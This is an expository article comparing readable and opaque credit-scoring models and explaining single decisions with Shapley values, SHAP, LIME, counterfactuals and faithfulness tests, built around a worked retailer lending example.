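Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared six methods on 24 real datasets, including RuleFit, which produces a weighted list of if-then rules. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, used records of credit defaults in Taiwan. *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2025) concerns companies' bonds. Their AUCs were:

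| Data | Readable model | Opaque model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 real datasets, average | EBM: 0.908 | LightGBM: 0.909 | 0.001 |
| 24 real datasets, average | RuleFit: 0.900 | LightGBM: 0.909 | 0.009 |
| FICO home-equity credit | Logistic regression: 0.789 | XGBoost: 0.801 | 0.012 |
| FICO home-equity credit | Points score: 0.776 | XGBoost: 0.801 | 0.025 |
| Taiwan credit defaults | Logistic regression: 0.719 | XGBoost: 0.775 | 0.056 |
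| Bond defaults | Decision tree: 0.937 | XGBoost: 0.991 | 0.054 |
| Bond defaults | Logistic regression: 0.637 | XGBoost: 0.991 | 0.354 |

The large gaps mostly involve logistic regression, the least flexible of the readable models. A single decision tree closes about 85% of the gap on the bond data. An AUC of 0.99 for something as uncertain as default is also suspicious, so a developer who sees it should check whether information about the outcome leaked into the inputs.

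Broader comparisons disagree about how close the best readable models come to opaque ones in performance. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested seven kinds of GAM against seven common models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM ranks ahead of XGBoost on a collection of regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), XGBoost outperforms ordinary GAMs, and a more flexible readable model closes only about a third of the gap.

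There is also no dependable way to know in advance which readable model will perform best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) were among the leaders in regression, but no stable ranking emerged in classification tasks, such as predicting default.

The strongest evidence for opaque models comes from leaderboards. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods with Elo, the chess rating system, based on how often they beat each other. The best linear model scored 919, against 1,532 for LightGBM and 1,569 for the leading neural network. Elo doesn't measure the size of each win, but the margins were also substantial. The best method on each dataset had on average 30.6% less error than the linear model and 8.3% less than LightGBM. Kumo-Tabular, an opaque foundation model for tables, leads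 the more recent leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 51 datasets and 99 methods.

Rudin (2025) claims in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many problems with unpredictable outcomes. The results above now make that claim look too strong for tabular data in general. But a poor result for linear models doesn't count against EBMs, and a lender needs to know the gap on its own applicants.

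### Many models, nearly the same accuracy

The gap is often small because very different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) defines the Rashomon set as all the models of a given type that perform about as well as the best one. If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and the retailer would tolerate 10.2%, every model of that type with an error rate of 10.2% or less belongs to the set. Customers who miss payments also tend to have high utilisation, so one model in the set might rely mainly on M and another mainly on U.

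Rudin attributes the effect to noise, meaning outcomes the inputs don't determine. For example, two loan applicants can have identical records, but one then loses a job and defaults. A complex model tends to fit these chance events in the old data and do worse on new applicants. This pushes developers towards simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. Since simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, a large set of good models is likely to include a readable one.

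Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), reported much the same in his reply to Breiman. His models performed equally well with 27 to 36 inputs, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. This is one company's experience with its own data, but it is relevant to the retailer, which also has to score credit.

The theory doesn't guarantee a readable model, because it requires enough noise and a simple type of model that can approximate the complicated one. In the experiments in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), when the Rashomon set was large, most methods performed similarly and there were simpler models that were also accurate. These results suggest that the retailer can train several very different models and compare them. If their results are close, it is worth searching for a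 readable one. If XGBoost is clearly ahead, the simpler models may be missing a curved relationship or a combination of inputs, and an EBM with pair terms is a sensible next model to try.

*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that GAMs with similar accuracy can have visibly different curves. The utilisation curve therefore shows only how this model treats utilisation, and a similarly accurate model might give the applicant different reasons.

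### Size and secrecy

Readable models can become too large to read. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes decision trees as increasingly cumbersome when there are many inputs. In Krishnamoorthy's comparison, the average EBM had 2,278 table entries to inspect, more than the 1,674 end points of the average XGBoost model. RuleFit had 133 rules and terms. These units aren't equally complicated, so the counts are only a rough guide.

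Explaining one applicant's score from an additive model is easier than auditing the whole model. If the model has ten inputs and no pair terms, ten contributions explain the score, however many entries the model's tables have.

Some companies want opaque models for commercial reasons. Rudin acknowledges that a business charging for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could use a simple published model instead. But a company can also keep a simple model secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if its owner disclosed it. The retailer can likewise keep its scorecard from competitors while its own staff read it and tell applicants the reasons for decisions.

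Kanziga and colleagues tried a compromise in which XGBoost corrects the errors of a logistic scorecard. If the scorecard gave 0.25 and the correction added 0.07, the scorecard's readable share of the result would be 0.25/0.32, or 78%. The combined model matched XGBoost's accuracy on the Taiwan data, but only 6.3% of cases had a readable share of 90% or more. On East African survey data, used to predict who had a bank account, the share fell below 70% more often for some groups, with a gap of 18 percentage points between rural and urban people and 32 points between people with at most primary education and those with more. A lender using this design could give its least educated applicants the weakest explanations.

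### Letting a language model read and a rule decide

None of the readable models above can take a bank statement or a letter as input. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate language and vision, where the text or image usually determines the right answer. A business can use a language model to read these documents and still keep the decision readable.

Suppose applicants upload their credit card statements. The language model extracts each balance, limit and missed payment, and records the line where it found each one. Ordinary code calculates utilisation, and the scorecard adds up the points. Every step after the extraction can be explained exactly, and the same extracted facts always produce the same decision.

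The extraction remains opaque. Suppose the applicant has two cards with limits of €3,000 each, and owes €2,400 on one and nothing on the other. Utilisation is 40%, which brings the total to 8 points, so the software should accept. If the language model fails to extract the second card, utilisation becomes 80%, the total rises to 17 points and the software declines. The letter would accurately report the 80% utilisation that the scorecard used, but that figure would be wrong. The applicant could still spot the error, and a clerk could check the figure against the statement.

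This works only if the extracted items are facts that someone can check. If the retailer asks the language model to rate "financial responsibility" from 1 to 5 and enters that number in the scorecard, the scorecard looks readable but still depends on an opaque judgement.

A language model can also draft the rules, for example by turning a lending policy into a table of points. Once a person has approved the table and locked it against changes, its decisions are as readable as those from a table a person wrote. This doesn't explain why the model proposed 75% as a threshold, so the retailer should test the draft on past applications and make sure someone can justify each threshold on its merits.

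### Criteria for choosing

For a decision that requires reasons and uses a modest table of inputs, the retailer should start with a readable model and switch only if an opaque one brings a gain it can measure. These checks should settle most cases:

1. Is the readable candidate a serious one? Beating a basic logistic regression proves little. Schwartz and colleagues used an opaque model to identify the 10 most useful inputs in LendingClub's loan data, then trained readable models on them that performed comparably with 88.5% fewer inputs.
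2. What is the gain worth at the actual cut-off? AUC covers the whole ranking, but the retailer only acts at 0.18. It should count the extra defaults avoided and the extra good customers accepted on recent applications that neither model has seen.
3. Can the clerk use the model? Someone who handles complaints should be able to work out a score and say what would change it.
4. Are the inputs text or images? If so, a language model can extract facts for a fixed rule, provided that people can check those facts.
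5. If the opaque model still wins, can the retailer afford to test its explanations? That cost belongs in the comparison. So does the supplier's answer to a question based on one of Rudin's proposals: how accurate was the best readable model you tried?

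## Explaining a single score: input shares and reversing changes

Suppose the retailer chooses the opaque model after the comparison and scores applicants with something like XGBoost. Nobody can understand the model by reading it, but the retailer can run it as often as it likes on real or invented applicants. Most post-hoc explanations of a single score come from comparing the results of such runs.

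A feature attribution gives each input a share of the score, and these shares provide the ranking of reasons for a US adverse action notice. A counterfactual explanation can show an EU applicant which changes would have reversed the refusal.

For the declined applicant, both can start from the same eight scores. Each input takes either the applicant's value (M = 2, U = 80%, T = 4) or the reference customer's (M = 0, U = 30%, T = 36):

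| Inputs with the applicant's values | Predicted risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | Accepted |
| M | 0.16 | Accepted |
| U | 0.12 | Accepted |
| T | 0.10 | Accepted |
| M and U | 0.26 | Declined |
| M and T | 0.20 | Declined |
| U and T | 0.14 | Accepted |
| M, U and T | 0.32 | Declined |

The top row is the reference customer, the bottom row is the applicant, and the six rows in between mix their values. Two missed payments raise the risk by 0.08 for someone who otherwise matches the reference customer (0.08 to 0.16), but by 0.18 for someone with the applicant's utilisation and time as a customer (0.14 to 0.32). The missed payments therefore have no single effect on the risk, and any method that reports one figure for them has to combine several.

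### Shapley values

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing a team's winnings when its members contribute more together than separately. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adapts this method to explain why a lender refused an application. It treats the inputs as the team members and divides among them the gap between the applicant's score and the reference customer's.

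Start with the reference customer at 0.08 and switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much each switch adds. The amounts depend on the order, so do it in every possible order and take the average:

| Order of switching | M adds | U adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, U, T | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| M, T, U | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| U, M, T | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| U, T, M | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
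| T, M, U | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T, U, M | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.127 | 0.077 | 0.037 |

Every row adds up to 0.24, the whole gap, so the averages do too (before rounding). The general formula for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference customer's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With three inputs, the fractions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. For missed payments:

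$$\phi_M = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.16-0.08) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.26-0.12) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.20-0.10) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.32-0.14) = 0.127$$

Nair and colleagues prefer to divide the gap in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because developers usually fit credit models on that scale. For this applicant, the shares become 0.91, 0.53 and 0.25, in almost the same proportions as before.

### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known use of Shapley values in machine learning. Its main selling point is a theorem, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates. Among methods that explain a score by adding up one number per input, only Shapley values have all of these properties:

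- Local accuracy: the shares and the starting value add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: an absent input gets no share.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes the same or more, its share does not fall.

The theorem determines how to divide the gap once the values of $v(S)$ are known, but someone still has to choose what stands in for an "absent" input, and that choice can change the reasons in the letter. The worked example takes the missing values from one reference customer, a method researchers call Baseline Shapley. SHAP instead averages the model's score over many possible values of the absent inputs, often drawn from a background sample of past customers.

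The number of combinations doubles with each input. Three inputs need 8 model runs and twenty need about a million. Nair and colleagues regard twenty inputs as roughly the practical limit for the exact calculation with one reference. KernelSHAP, a version for any type of model, therefore tries only some combinations and estimates the shares from them. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used it on a model with 12 inputs, trying 1,500 of the 4,096 combinations with 40 background records. Each explanation took about 2.5 seconds, and running it again with different random choices gave slightly different shares.

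### How the reference changes the reasons

We can also compare the applicant with another 4-month customer who has no missed payments and uses 30% of their credit. That customer scores 0.10, so the gap is now 0.22. Missed payments account for 0.14 of the gap and utilisation for 0.08. Time as a customer now has a share of 0 because it is the same for both people.

Both calculations are correct. One explains why the applicant looks riskier than a three-year customer, and the other explains why the applicant looks riskier than another newcomer. The zero does not mean that the model ignores tenure, because the same applicant would have scored 0.26 instead of 0.32 with 36 months as a customer.

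Nair and colleagues list several possible references. Lenders often use a customer with very good values on every input, though Nair and colleagues think percentiles such as the median are more reasonable. The most favourable choice for the applicant is the nearest point at which the lender would have said yes, but then every applicant has a different reference and the lender may struggle to explain the differences between letters.

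Regulation B points US lenders towards comparing a declined applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Even among people who only just passed, the choice of whom to compare with can change the explanation, as Sudjianto and Burakov found with simulated credit records. They compared each declined applicant with 50 who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant in the model's decision trees. Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less, since replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, which they knew because they had written it, changed the leading reason for only 7%.

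In their most pronounced case, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and used 53% of the available credit. The random near-passers also used 53% of their credit on average, and about half had no late payments. Compared with them, late payments contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 log-odds units, and credit use contributed −0.07. A share can exceed the gap when other inputs help the applicant. The similar near-passers all had late payments but used only 27% of their credit on average. Compared with them, late payments contributed 0.61 and credit use 1.14. For the same person and the same model, a letter based on the first comparison would cite overdue accounts as the main concern, while one based on the second would cite card balances.

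The retailer should therefore fix its reference group before it explains any refusals, write down why it chose that group, and use it for everyone. Otherwise an employee who dislikes a reason can look for a reference group that removes it.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the opaque model with a simple formula that should behave like it near one applicant. It works like this:

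1. Make many variations of the applicant's record by changing its inputs at random.
2. Run the opaque model on each one.
3. Give more weight to variations that are closer to the real applicant.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results and report its coefficients as the explanation.

The eight scores can stand in for the variations. An ordinary least-squares fit that weights them all equally gives

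$$\text{risk} \approx 0.055 + 0.125\,m + 0.075\,u + 0.035\,t$$

where each letter is 1 if that input has the applicant's value and 0 if it has the reference customer's. The coefficients are close to the Shapley values, but the formula predicts 0.29 for the applicant and the model's score is 0.32. A linear formula cannot reproduce the extra risk that this model adds when missed payments and high utilisation occur together. It also gets a decision wrong. For someone with two missed payments but the reference customer's utilisation and tenure, the formula predicts 0.18, a refusal, whereas the model gives 0.16 and accepts.

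KernelSHAP fits the same kind of formula with different weights. If the retailer forces the formula to give exactly 0.08 and 0.32 and fits the other six scores as closely as possible, the coefficients are 0.127, 0.077 and 0.037, which are the Shapley values.

Real LIME gives more weight to nearby variations, which improves the fit close to the applicant and worsens it further away. Nair and colleagues consider it unsuitable for explaining refusals when the declined applicant and the accepted reference are far apart, since one straight line may not describe the model across that distance. The fit can be poor even nearby. In Patel's experiment, the linear formulas typically captured a little over half of the variation in the model's output around each person ($R^2$ of 0.545), and a fifth captured less than half.

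### Searching for a change that reverses the refusal

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that would have led to acceptance:

$$\min_{x' \in A} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < 0.18$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's record, $x'$ is a changed version of it, $f$ is the model and $d$ measures the size of the change. $A$ is the set of changes the retailer is willing to suggest. For three inputs and two values each, the search is short:

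| Change to the reference customer's value | New risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation to 30% | 0.20 | Declined |
| Time as a customer to 36 months | 0.26 | Declined |
| Missed payments to none | 0.14 | Accepted |
| Utilisation to 30% and time to 36 months | 0.16 | Accepted |

A fuller search would also try values in between, such as one missed payment or 12 months. It would then need a way to compare changes to different inputs, such as clearing one missed payment and waiting a year. A common method is to divide each change by how much that input varies among customers, but someone still has to choose the scale, and a different scale can produce a different "smallest" change.

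The scorecard that the retailer could have used instead gives the opposite results. It also gave this applicant 0.32, but lower utilisation would have been enough on its own and a clean payment record would not. A counterfactual applies only to the model it was computed for, so an applicant who reads it as general financial advice may work on the wrong thing.

### Why a large share may offer no way out

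Missed payments have the largest share, and clearing them would reverse the refusal. But if the applicant really missed two payments, they can only wait for the entries to drop off the record. The share is still useful if the entries are mistakes, because the applicant then knows which data to dispute.

The applicant can do most about utilisation, by paying down a card, but in this model that would not have been enough without a longer history with the retailer. Reaching the reference customer's 36 months would take another 32, so advising the applicant to pay down the card and reapply then would be accurate but not very helpful. The retailer should test shorter waits before writing to the applicant. Nair and colleagues suggest searching only among the inputs that a person can change. This usually gives a longer route than an unrestricted search, but one that the person can follow.

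Subtracting shares from the score is also a mistake. Taking off the 0.127 for missed payments leaves 0.193, which would still be a refusal, but when that input is changed the model gives 0.14, which is an acceptance. Taking off the shares of utilisation and tenure leaves 0.207, but changing both inputs gives 0.16, also an acceptance. A share is an average over several mixed customers, and in this table subtracting shares predicts the wrong outcome for both of the changes that would have worked.

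Counterfactuals have weaknesses too. The model is an estimate, so a change that brings an applicant just below the fixed cut-off of 0.18 might have failed with slightly different training data. Predictions from tree-based models also move in jumps, so a tiny difference between two people can produce a large difference in predicted risk, which Nair and colleagues consider hard to justify to an applicant. An applicant who makes the suggested change may still be rejected, because the retailer may have retrained the model by the time they reapply.

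### Correlated inputs

Missed payments and high utilisation tend to go together, so equally accurate models can rely on either one. The shares then reflect which one the model came to rely on during training, which is almost arbitrary.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two correlated inputs affect the outcome equally, no ranking can be both true of each model and the same across all equally accurate models, unless it leaves the order of those two inputs open. This is because for any model that gives the first input a larger share, there is an equally accurate model with the shares reversed.

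One proposed remedy is conditional SHAP, which fills in an absent input with values that usually go with the known ones. If the known input is two missed payments, it averages over the utilisation of people who have missed two. According to the theorem, this doesn't help when the two inputs have equal effects, though it can when the effects differ. The accompanying experiment also showed no benefit in the equal case, but it used a setting in the standard SHAP software that only approximates the theoretical method.

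Another drawback of conditional SHAP for lenders is that it can give a share to an input the model never uses, if that input helps predict one the model does use. Patel cites researchers who describe the choice as one between being true to the model and being true to the data, and who say neither is right for every purpose. A US notice has to state factors that the creditor actually considered or scored, so being true to the model should take priority here.

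Grouping related inputs is more promising. Nair and colleagues tested their method on a simulated set of credit card applicants with ten inputs. For one applicant, with a predicted risk of 0.858, three measures of overdue debt accounted for 31%, 17% and 29% of the gap, and the age of the credit history accounted for 27%. A lender listing the top four reasons would have named overdue debt three times. When they treated the three measures as one input, it accounted for 76% of the gap, and the explanation became easy to state.

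*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports the same remedy by proving that shares for individual inputs can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and that shares for whole groups can succeed. The retailer could group missed payments and utilisation, which would have a joint share of 0.20, compared with 0.04 for tenure. But the letter would be vaguer. An applicant who reads "your use and repayment of credit" can't tell which of the two to look at, and Regulation B requires specific reasons.

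### Customers who could not exist

Six of the eight customers in the worked table are mixtures. With only three inputs, all six are believable people. With more inputs, mixing can create records that make no sense, such as Patel's example of a 17-year-old with a doctorate. The training data contains nothing like these records, so the model's output for them is close to guesswork, yet SHAP and LIME include that output in the explanation. A dishonest developer can also use such records to hide a model's bad behavior, since the model can behave well on impossible records and badly on real ones.

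Suppose the retailer adds card balance and credit limit as inputs. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so a mixed record with the applicant's 80% utilisation and the reference customer's balance and limit would be inconsistent. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by switching all three together. In their simulation, the model was then about as accurate on the mixed records as on the declined applicants. That is reassuring for carefully grouped inputs, but they didn't check whether combinations across groups were plausible.

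### Changing the input and changing the risk

An attribution describes how the model's output depends on its inputs, not whether changing an input would make the person more likely to repay. For example, someone could pay off a card with money borrowed from a relative. This would lower their utilisation figure and therefore the model's score, but they would owe as much as before.

An input's share can also make no sense as advice. The applicant in Sudjianto and Burakov's pronounced case had a credit history of more than 24 years, and its length counted against them by 0.40 log-odds units in the comparison with random near-passers. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately designed the example so that a short history lowers the risk of people with high utilisation. The share correctly reflected that pattern, but a lender who wrote "your credit history is too long" would baffle the customer.

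Lenders can prevent some of this by constraining the model. Nair and colleagues trained a neural network in which more overdue accounts could never lower the predicted risk, with similar rules for five other inputs. On new data its AUC was 0.797, against 0.787 for an unconstrained network, so the constraints did not reduce accuracy in this simulated dataset. With such a model, falling behind on an account cannot appear in a counterfactual as a way to lower the predicted risk.

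### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

The best-known theoretical result against SHAP comes from *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024). The paper proves that for moderately rich types of model, any method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves around a particular person. A method is complete if its shares add up to the whole gap, and linear if its shares for the sum of two models equal the sums of its shares for each. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.

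For example, suppose two models predict risk from utilisation alone. In model A, the risk rises steadily from 0.08 at 30% utilisation, the reference customer's level, to 0.32 at 80%, the applicant's level. In model B, the risk starts and ends at the same values but peaks at 0.36 at 70% utilisation. Utilisation therefore has a share of 0.24 in both models. But if the applicant cuts utilisation to 70%, the risk falls to about 0.27 in model A and rises to 0.36 in model B, so the share doesn't show whether the cut would lower or raise the risk.

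The theorem shows that shares can fail this badly, but not that they fail for most applicants or most credit models. It doesn't apply to linear models, in which an input has the same effect everywhere. *Sum-of-Parts* calls the result unsurprising because nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. That seems a fair comment on the mathematics, but people do read shares as advice about what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues also report the problem in neural networks trained on real data.

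Their constructive result is more useful to the retailer. For a definite question, such as how income affects the predicted probability of default, simply running the model many times with different values can work better than SHAP. The retailer's table of changes does this on a small scale. One run with utilisation at 30% shows whether that change would have been enough, which no input share can show reliably.

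### What Huang and Marques-Silva proved

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a different objection, that an input can have a large share even if it played no part in the decision. Under their logical definition, an input is relevant to the decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the outcome, whatever the other inputs are. Otherwise, it is irrelevant.

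One of their small examples can be restated as a lending rule. Existing customers are accepted if their payment record is clean, and new customers are accepted if they have a guarantor. An existing customer who has a guarantor but has missed payments is refused. The guarantor is irrelevant, because an existing customer with missed payments is refused with or without one. Yet the guarantor's exact Shapley value is +0.125 when every combination of inputs is equally likely, compared with −0.25 for being an existing customer and −0.375 for the payment record.

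That last number is arithmetically correct. The calculation compares this person with all possible customers, including new ones, for whom a guarantor matters. If the reference is instead an existing customer with a clean record, the guarantor's share is zero, and if it is a new customer without a guarantor, the share is nonzero again.

Later papers by the same authors strengthen the case. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant input has the largest share. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. It leaves open which kinds of function have the problem, so the proofs don't show how often a credit model would mislead an applicant this way.

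Critics have replied that relevance and attribution are two different measures of importance, and that a share can be meaningful even when it disagrees with relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that people have promoted Shapley values by claiming that an input without influence gets zero. It adds that readers will take a large share as a sign that the input influenced this decision. Both sides have some merit, because the guarantor's 0.125 does mean something, but a refused customer would not consider it a reason for the refusal.

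Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé no longer reject Shapley values altogether. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps them and proposes a new definition of SHAP scores intended to remove the flaws. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) still calls the current use of Shapley values a prime example of provable lack of rigour, and reviews logic-based alternatives.

The logic-based approach also works on the retailer's eight scores. Two missed payments with 80% utilisation lead to refusal at either tenure. Two missed payments with a tenure of 4 months lead to refusal at either level of utilisation. No smaller set of inputs guarantees refusal, so all three inputs are relevant. Clearing the missed payments would be enough to reverse the refusal because they appear in both sets. For a model with many inputs and many possible values, finding every such set can take far too long.

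### Binning an input

Lenders often group numbers into bands, or bins, before giving them to a model, as the retailer's scorecard does with utilisation. Patel tested how much this preparation affects explanations. He trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. He then kept the model unchanged and replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. He tried 3, 5 and 10 bands, either of equal width or with about equal numbers of people. Each time, he used SHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people.

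Both methods involve random sampling, so Patel first measured how much the share for age changed when he reran the same explanation on unchanged data. Binning changed SHAP's share by more than this in all six versions, typically by between 2.4 and 59 times as much. It changed LIME's share by more than LIME's own random variation in only two of the six, both with three bands. LIME's results varied about five times as much as SHAP's between identical runs, which may have hidden the effect of binning, so this doesn't make LIME the more dependable method.

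Binning changed the predicted category for at most 5.8% of people. However, between 45% and 94%, depending on the bands, stayed in the same category but had a clearly different SHAP share for age. A developer who checked only the model's accuracy after binning would have noticed almost no change.

Some of the change in the shares is legitimate, because a model that receives an age of 29 instead of 38 is responding to a different input. Patel shows that for KernelSHAP, the experiment is mathematically the same as explaining the original model for a person of a different age, against background people whose ages have also changed. He also tested only one input, one dataset and one type of model.

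Binning changed the order of the inputs much less than their shares. In every version, the typical person's top three inputs were the same before and after binning. Binning would therefore probably have little effect on a US notice that lists principal reasons. But a figure in a letter, such as "your utilisation added 7.7 percentage points to your risk", would depend on how the retailer had banded utilisation, so the retailer should store the bands with the explanation. It should also check LIME's settings, because LIME sorts numerical inputs into four bands of its own by default.

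## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

SHAP and LIME return a normal-looking list of numbers even when something has gone wrong, such as the software loading last month's model. A developer can't spot the fault by reading the list, but the retailer can test the explanation by changing the inputs it picks out, rerunning the model and checking whether the score responds as the explanation implies.

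### Keeping the reasons and removing them

Suppose the retailer's notice gives missed payments as the only reason for the refusal. Two measures that DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020, originally for text, apply here:

$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

$R$ is the set of inputs in the notice, and $s(x)$ is the applicant's score. In $x^{R}$, the inputs in $R$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference customer's values. In $x^{\setminus R}$, this is reversed.

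To measure sufficiency, the retailer keeps the two missed payments and changes everything else. The score drops to 0.16, so sufficiency is 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16. Despite the name, lower is better, because a low number means the named reasons are enough to keep the score high. To measure comprehensiveness, the retailer removes only the missed payments. The score drops to 0.14, so comprehensiveness is 0.32 − 0.14 = 0.18, and higher is better.

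| Reasons in the notice | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Utilisation | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Time as a customer | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Missed payments and utilisation | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Citing missed payments scores better on both measures than citing any other single reason. Adding utilisation improves both scores, and a notice that listed all three inputs would score perfectly without telling the applicant anything useful. The retailer should therefore compare only notices of the same length.

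These figures also do not reflect the cut-off. A customer with two missed payments who otherwise matched the reference customer would score 0.16 and be accepted. Adding 80% utilisation would raise the score to 0.26 and lead to a refusal. Even the best one-reason notice therefore omits part of the reason for the refusal, and the retailer would only notice this by checking the outcome as well as the score.

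### Testing the size of the shares

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test which inputs an explanation names. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests the numbers attached to them. It treats the shares as predictions of how far the score will fall when inputs change, and averages the squared errors:

$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

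Here $\phi$ is the list of shares and $I$ is a change to the applicant's record. A lower result is better, and 0 is perfect. In the retailer's example, an input counts as 1 if it has the applicant's value and 0 if it has the reference customer's. Changing only the missed payments gives $I = (1, 0, 0)$, for which the Shapley values predict a fall of 0.127, but the score falls by 0.18.

Someone has to decide which changes go into the average, and the choice can decide the result. Take the Shapley values (0.127, 0.077, 0.037) and a rival list (0.18, 0.12, 0.06), which simply records how far the score falls when each input changes on its own:

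| Changes tested | Infidelity of the Shapley values | Infidelity of the rival list |
|---|---|---|
| Each input on its own | 0.0018 | 0 |
| Every combination of inputs | 0.0013 | 0.0033 |

The rival list is perfect if the retailer changes one input at a time. It does worse than the Shapley values once inputs also change together, because its numbers add up to 0.36 and the whole gap is only 0.24. Both results are correct. An applicant who suspects that one entry on their record is wrong would find the rival list more useful.

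### Why the tests contradict each other

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They constructed a small model with four yes-or-no inputs and a score of 20 for the case to be explained. They then wrote three explanations, each of which gives its two highest-ranked inputs as the reasons:

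| Reasons given | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Inputs 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Inputs 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores better on one test. The model is an ordinary one, in that switching an input on never lowers its score. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen in real credit models. In the retailer's table, the best notice of each length happens to be the same for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

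Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflicts to three choices, which they identify in eight published tests: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The two rows of infidelity figures for the retailer differ only in the altered inputs used.

Researchers make these choices differently because the same explanation can mean different things. "Missed payments" on a notice could mean that the high score depended on missed payments, which comprehensiveness tests, or that missed payments were enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness only requires what an explanation states to be correct, so someone must first decide what it states.

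Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which found some faithfulness measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". That is a separate problem, because a measure can be unreliable even when everyone agrees on what it should measure. But if Shanklin and colleagues are right, more reliable measures alone won't produce a single best test, and the retailer has to decide what its notice means before choosing a test.

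### How a bank proposed to pick its reasons

Their case study is the method that Nair and colleagues developed at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The method ranks groups of related inputs, called factors, by their Shapley shares and puts the top ones in the adverse action notice.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that does best on one particular faithfulness test, so a bank that adopts the procedure has chosen that test, perhaps without realising it. In the test, the bank switches different groups of factors to the reference's values. A notice does well if the score tends to fall further when the group includes more of the factors listed in the notice.

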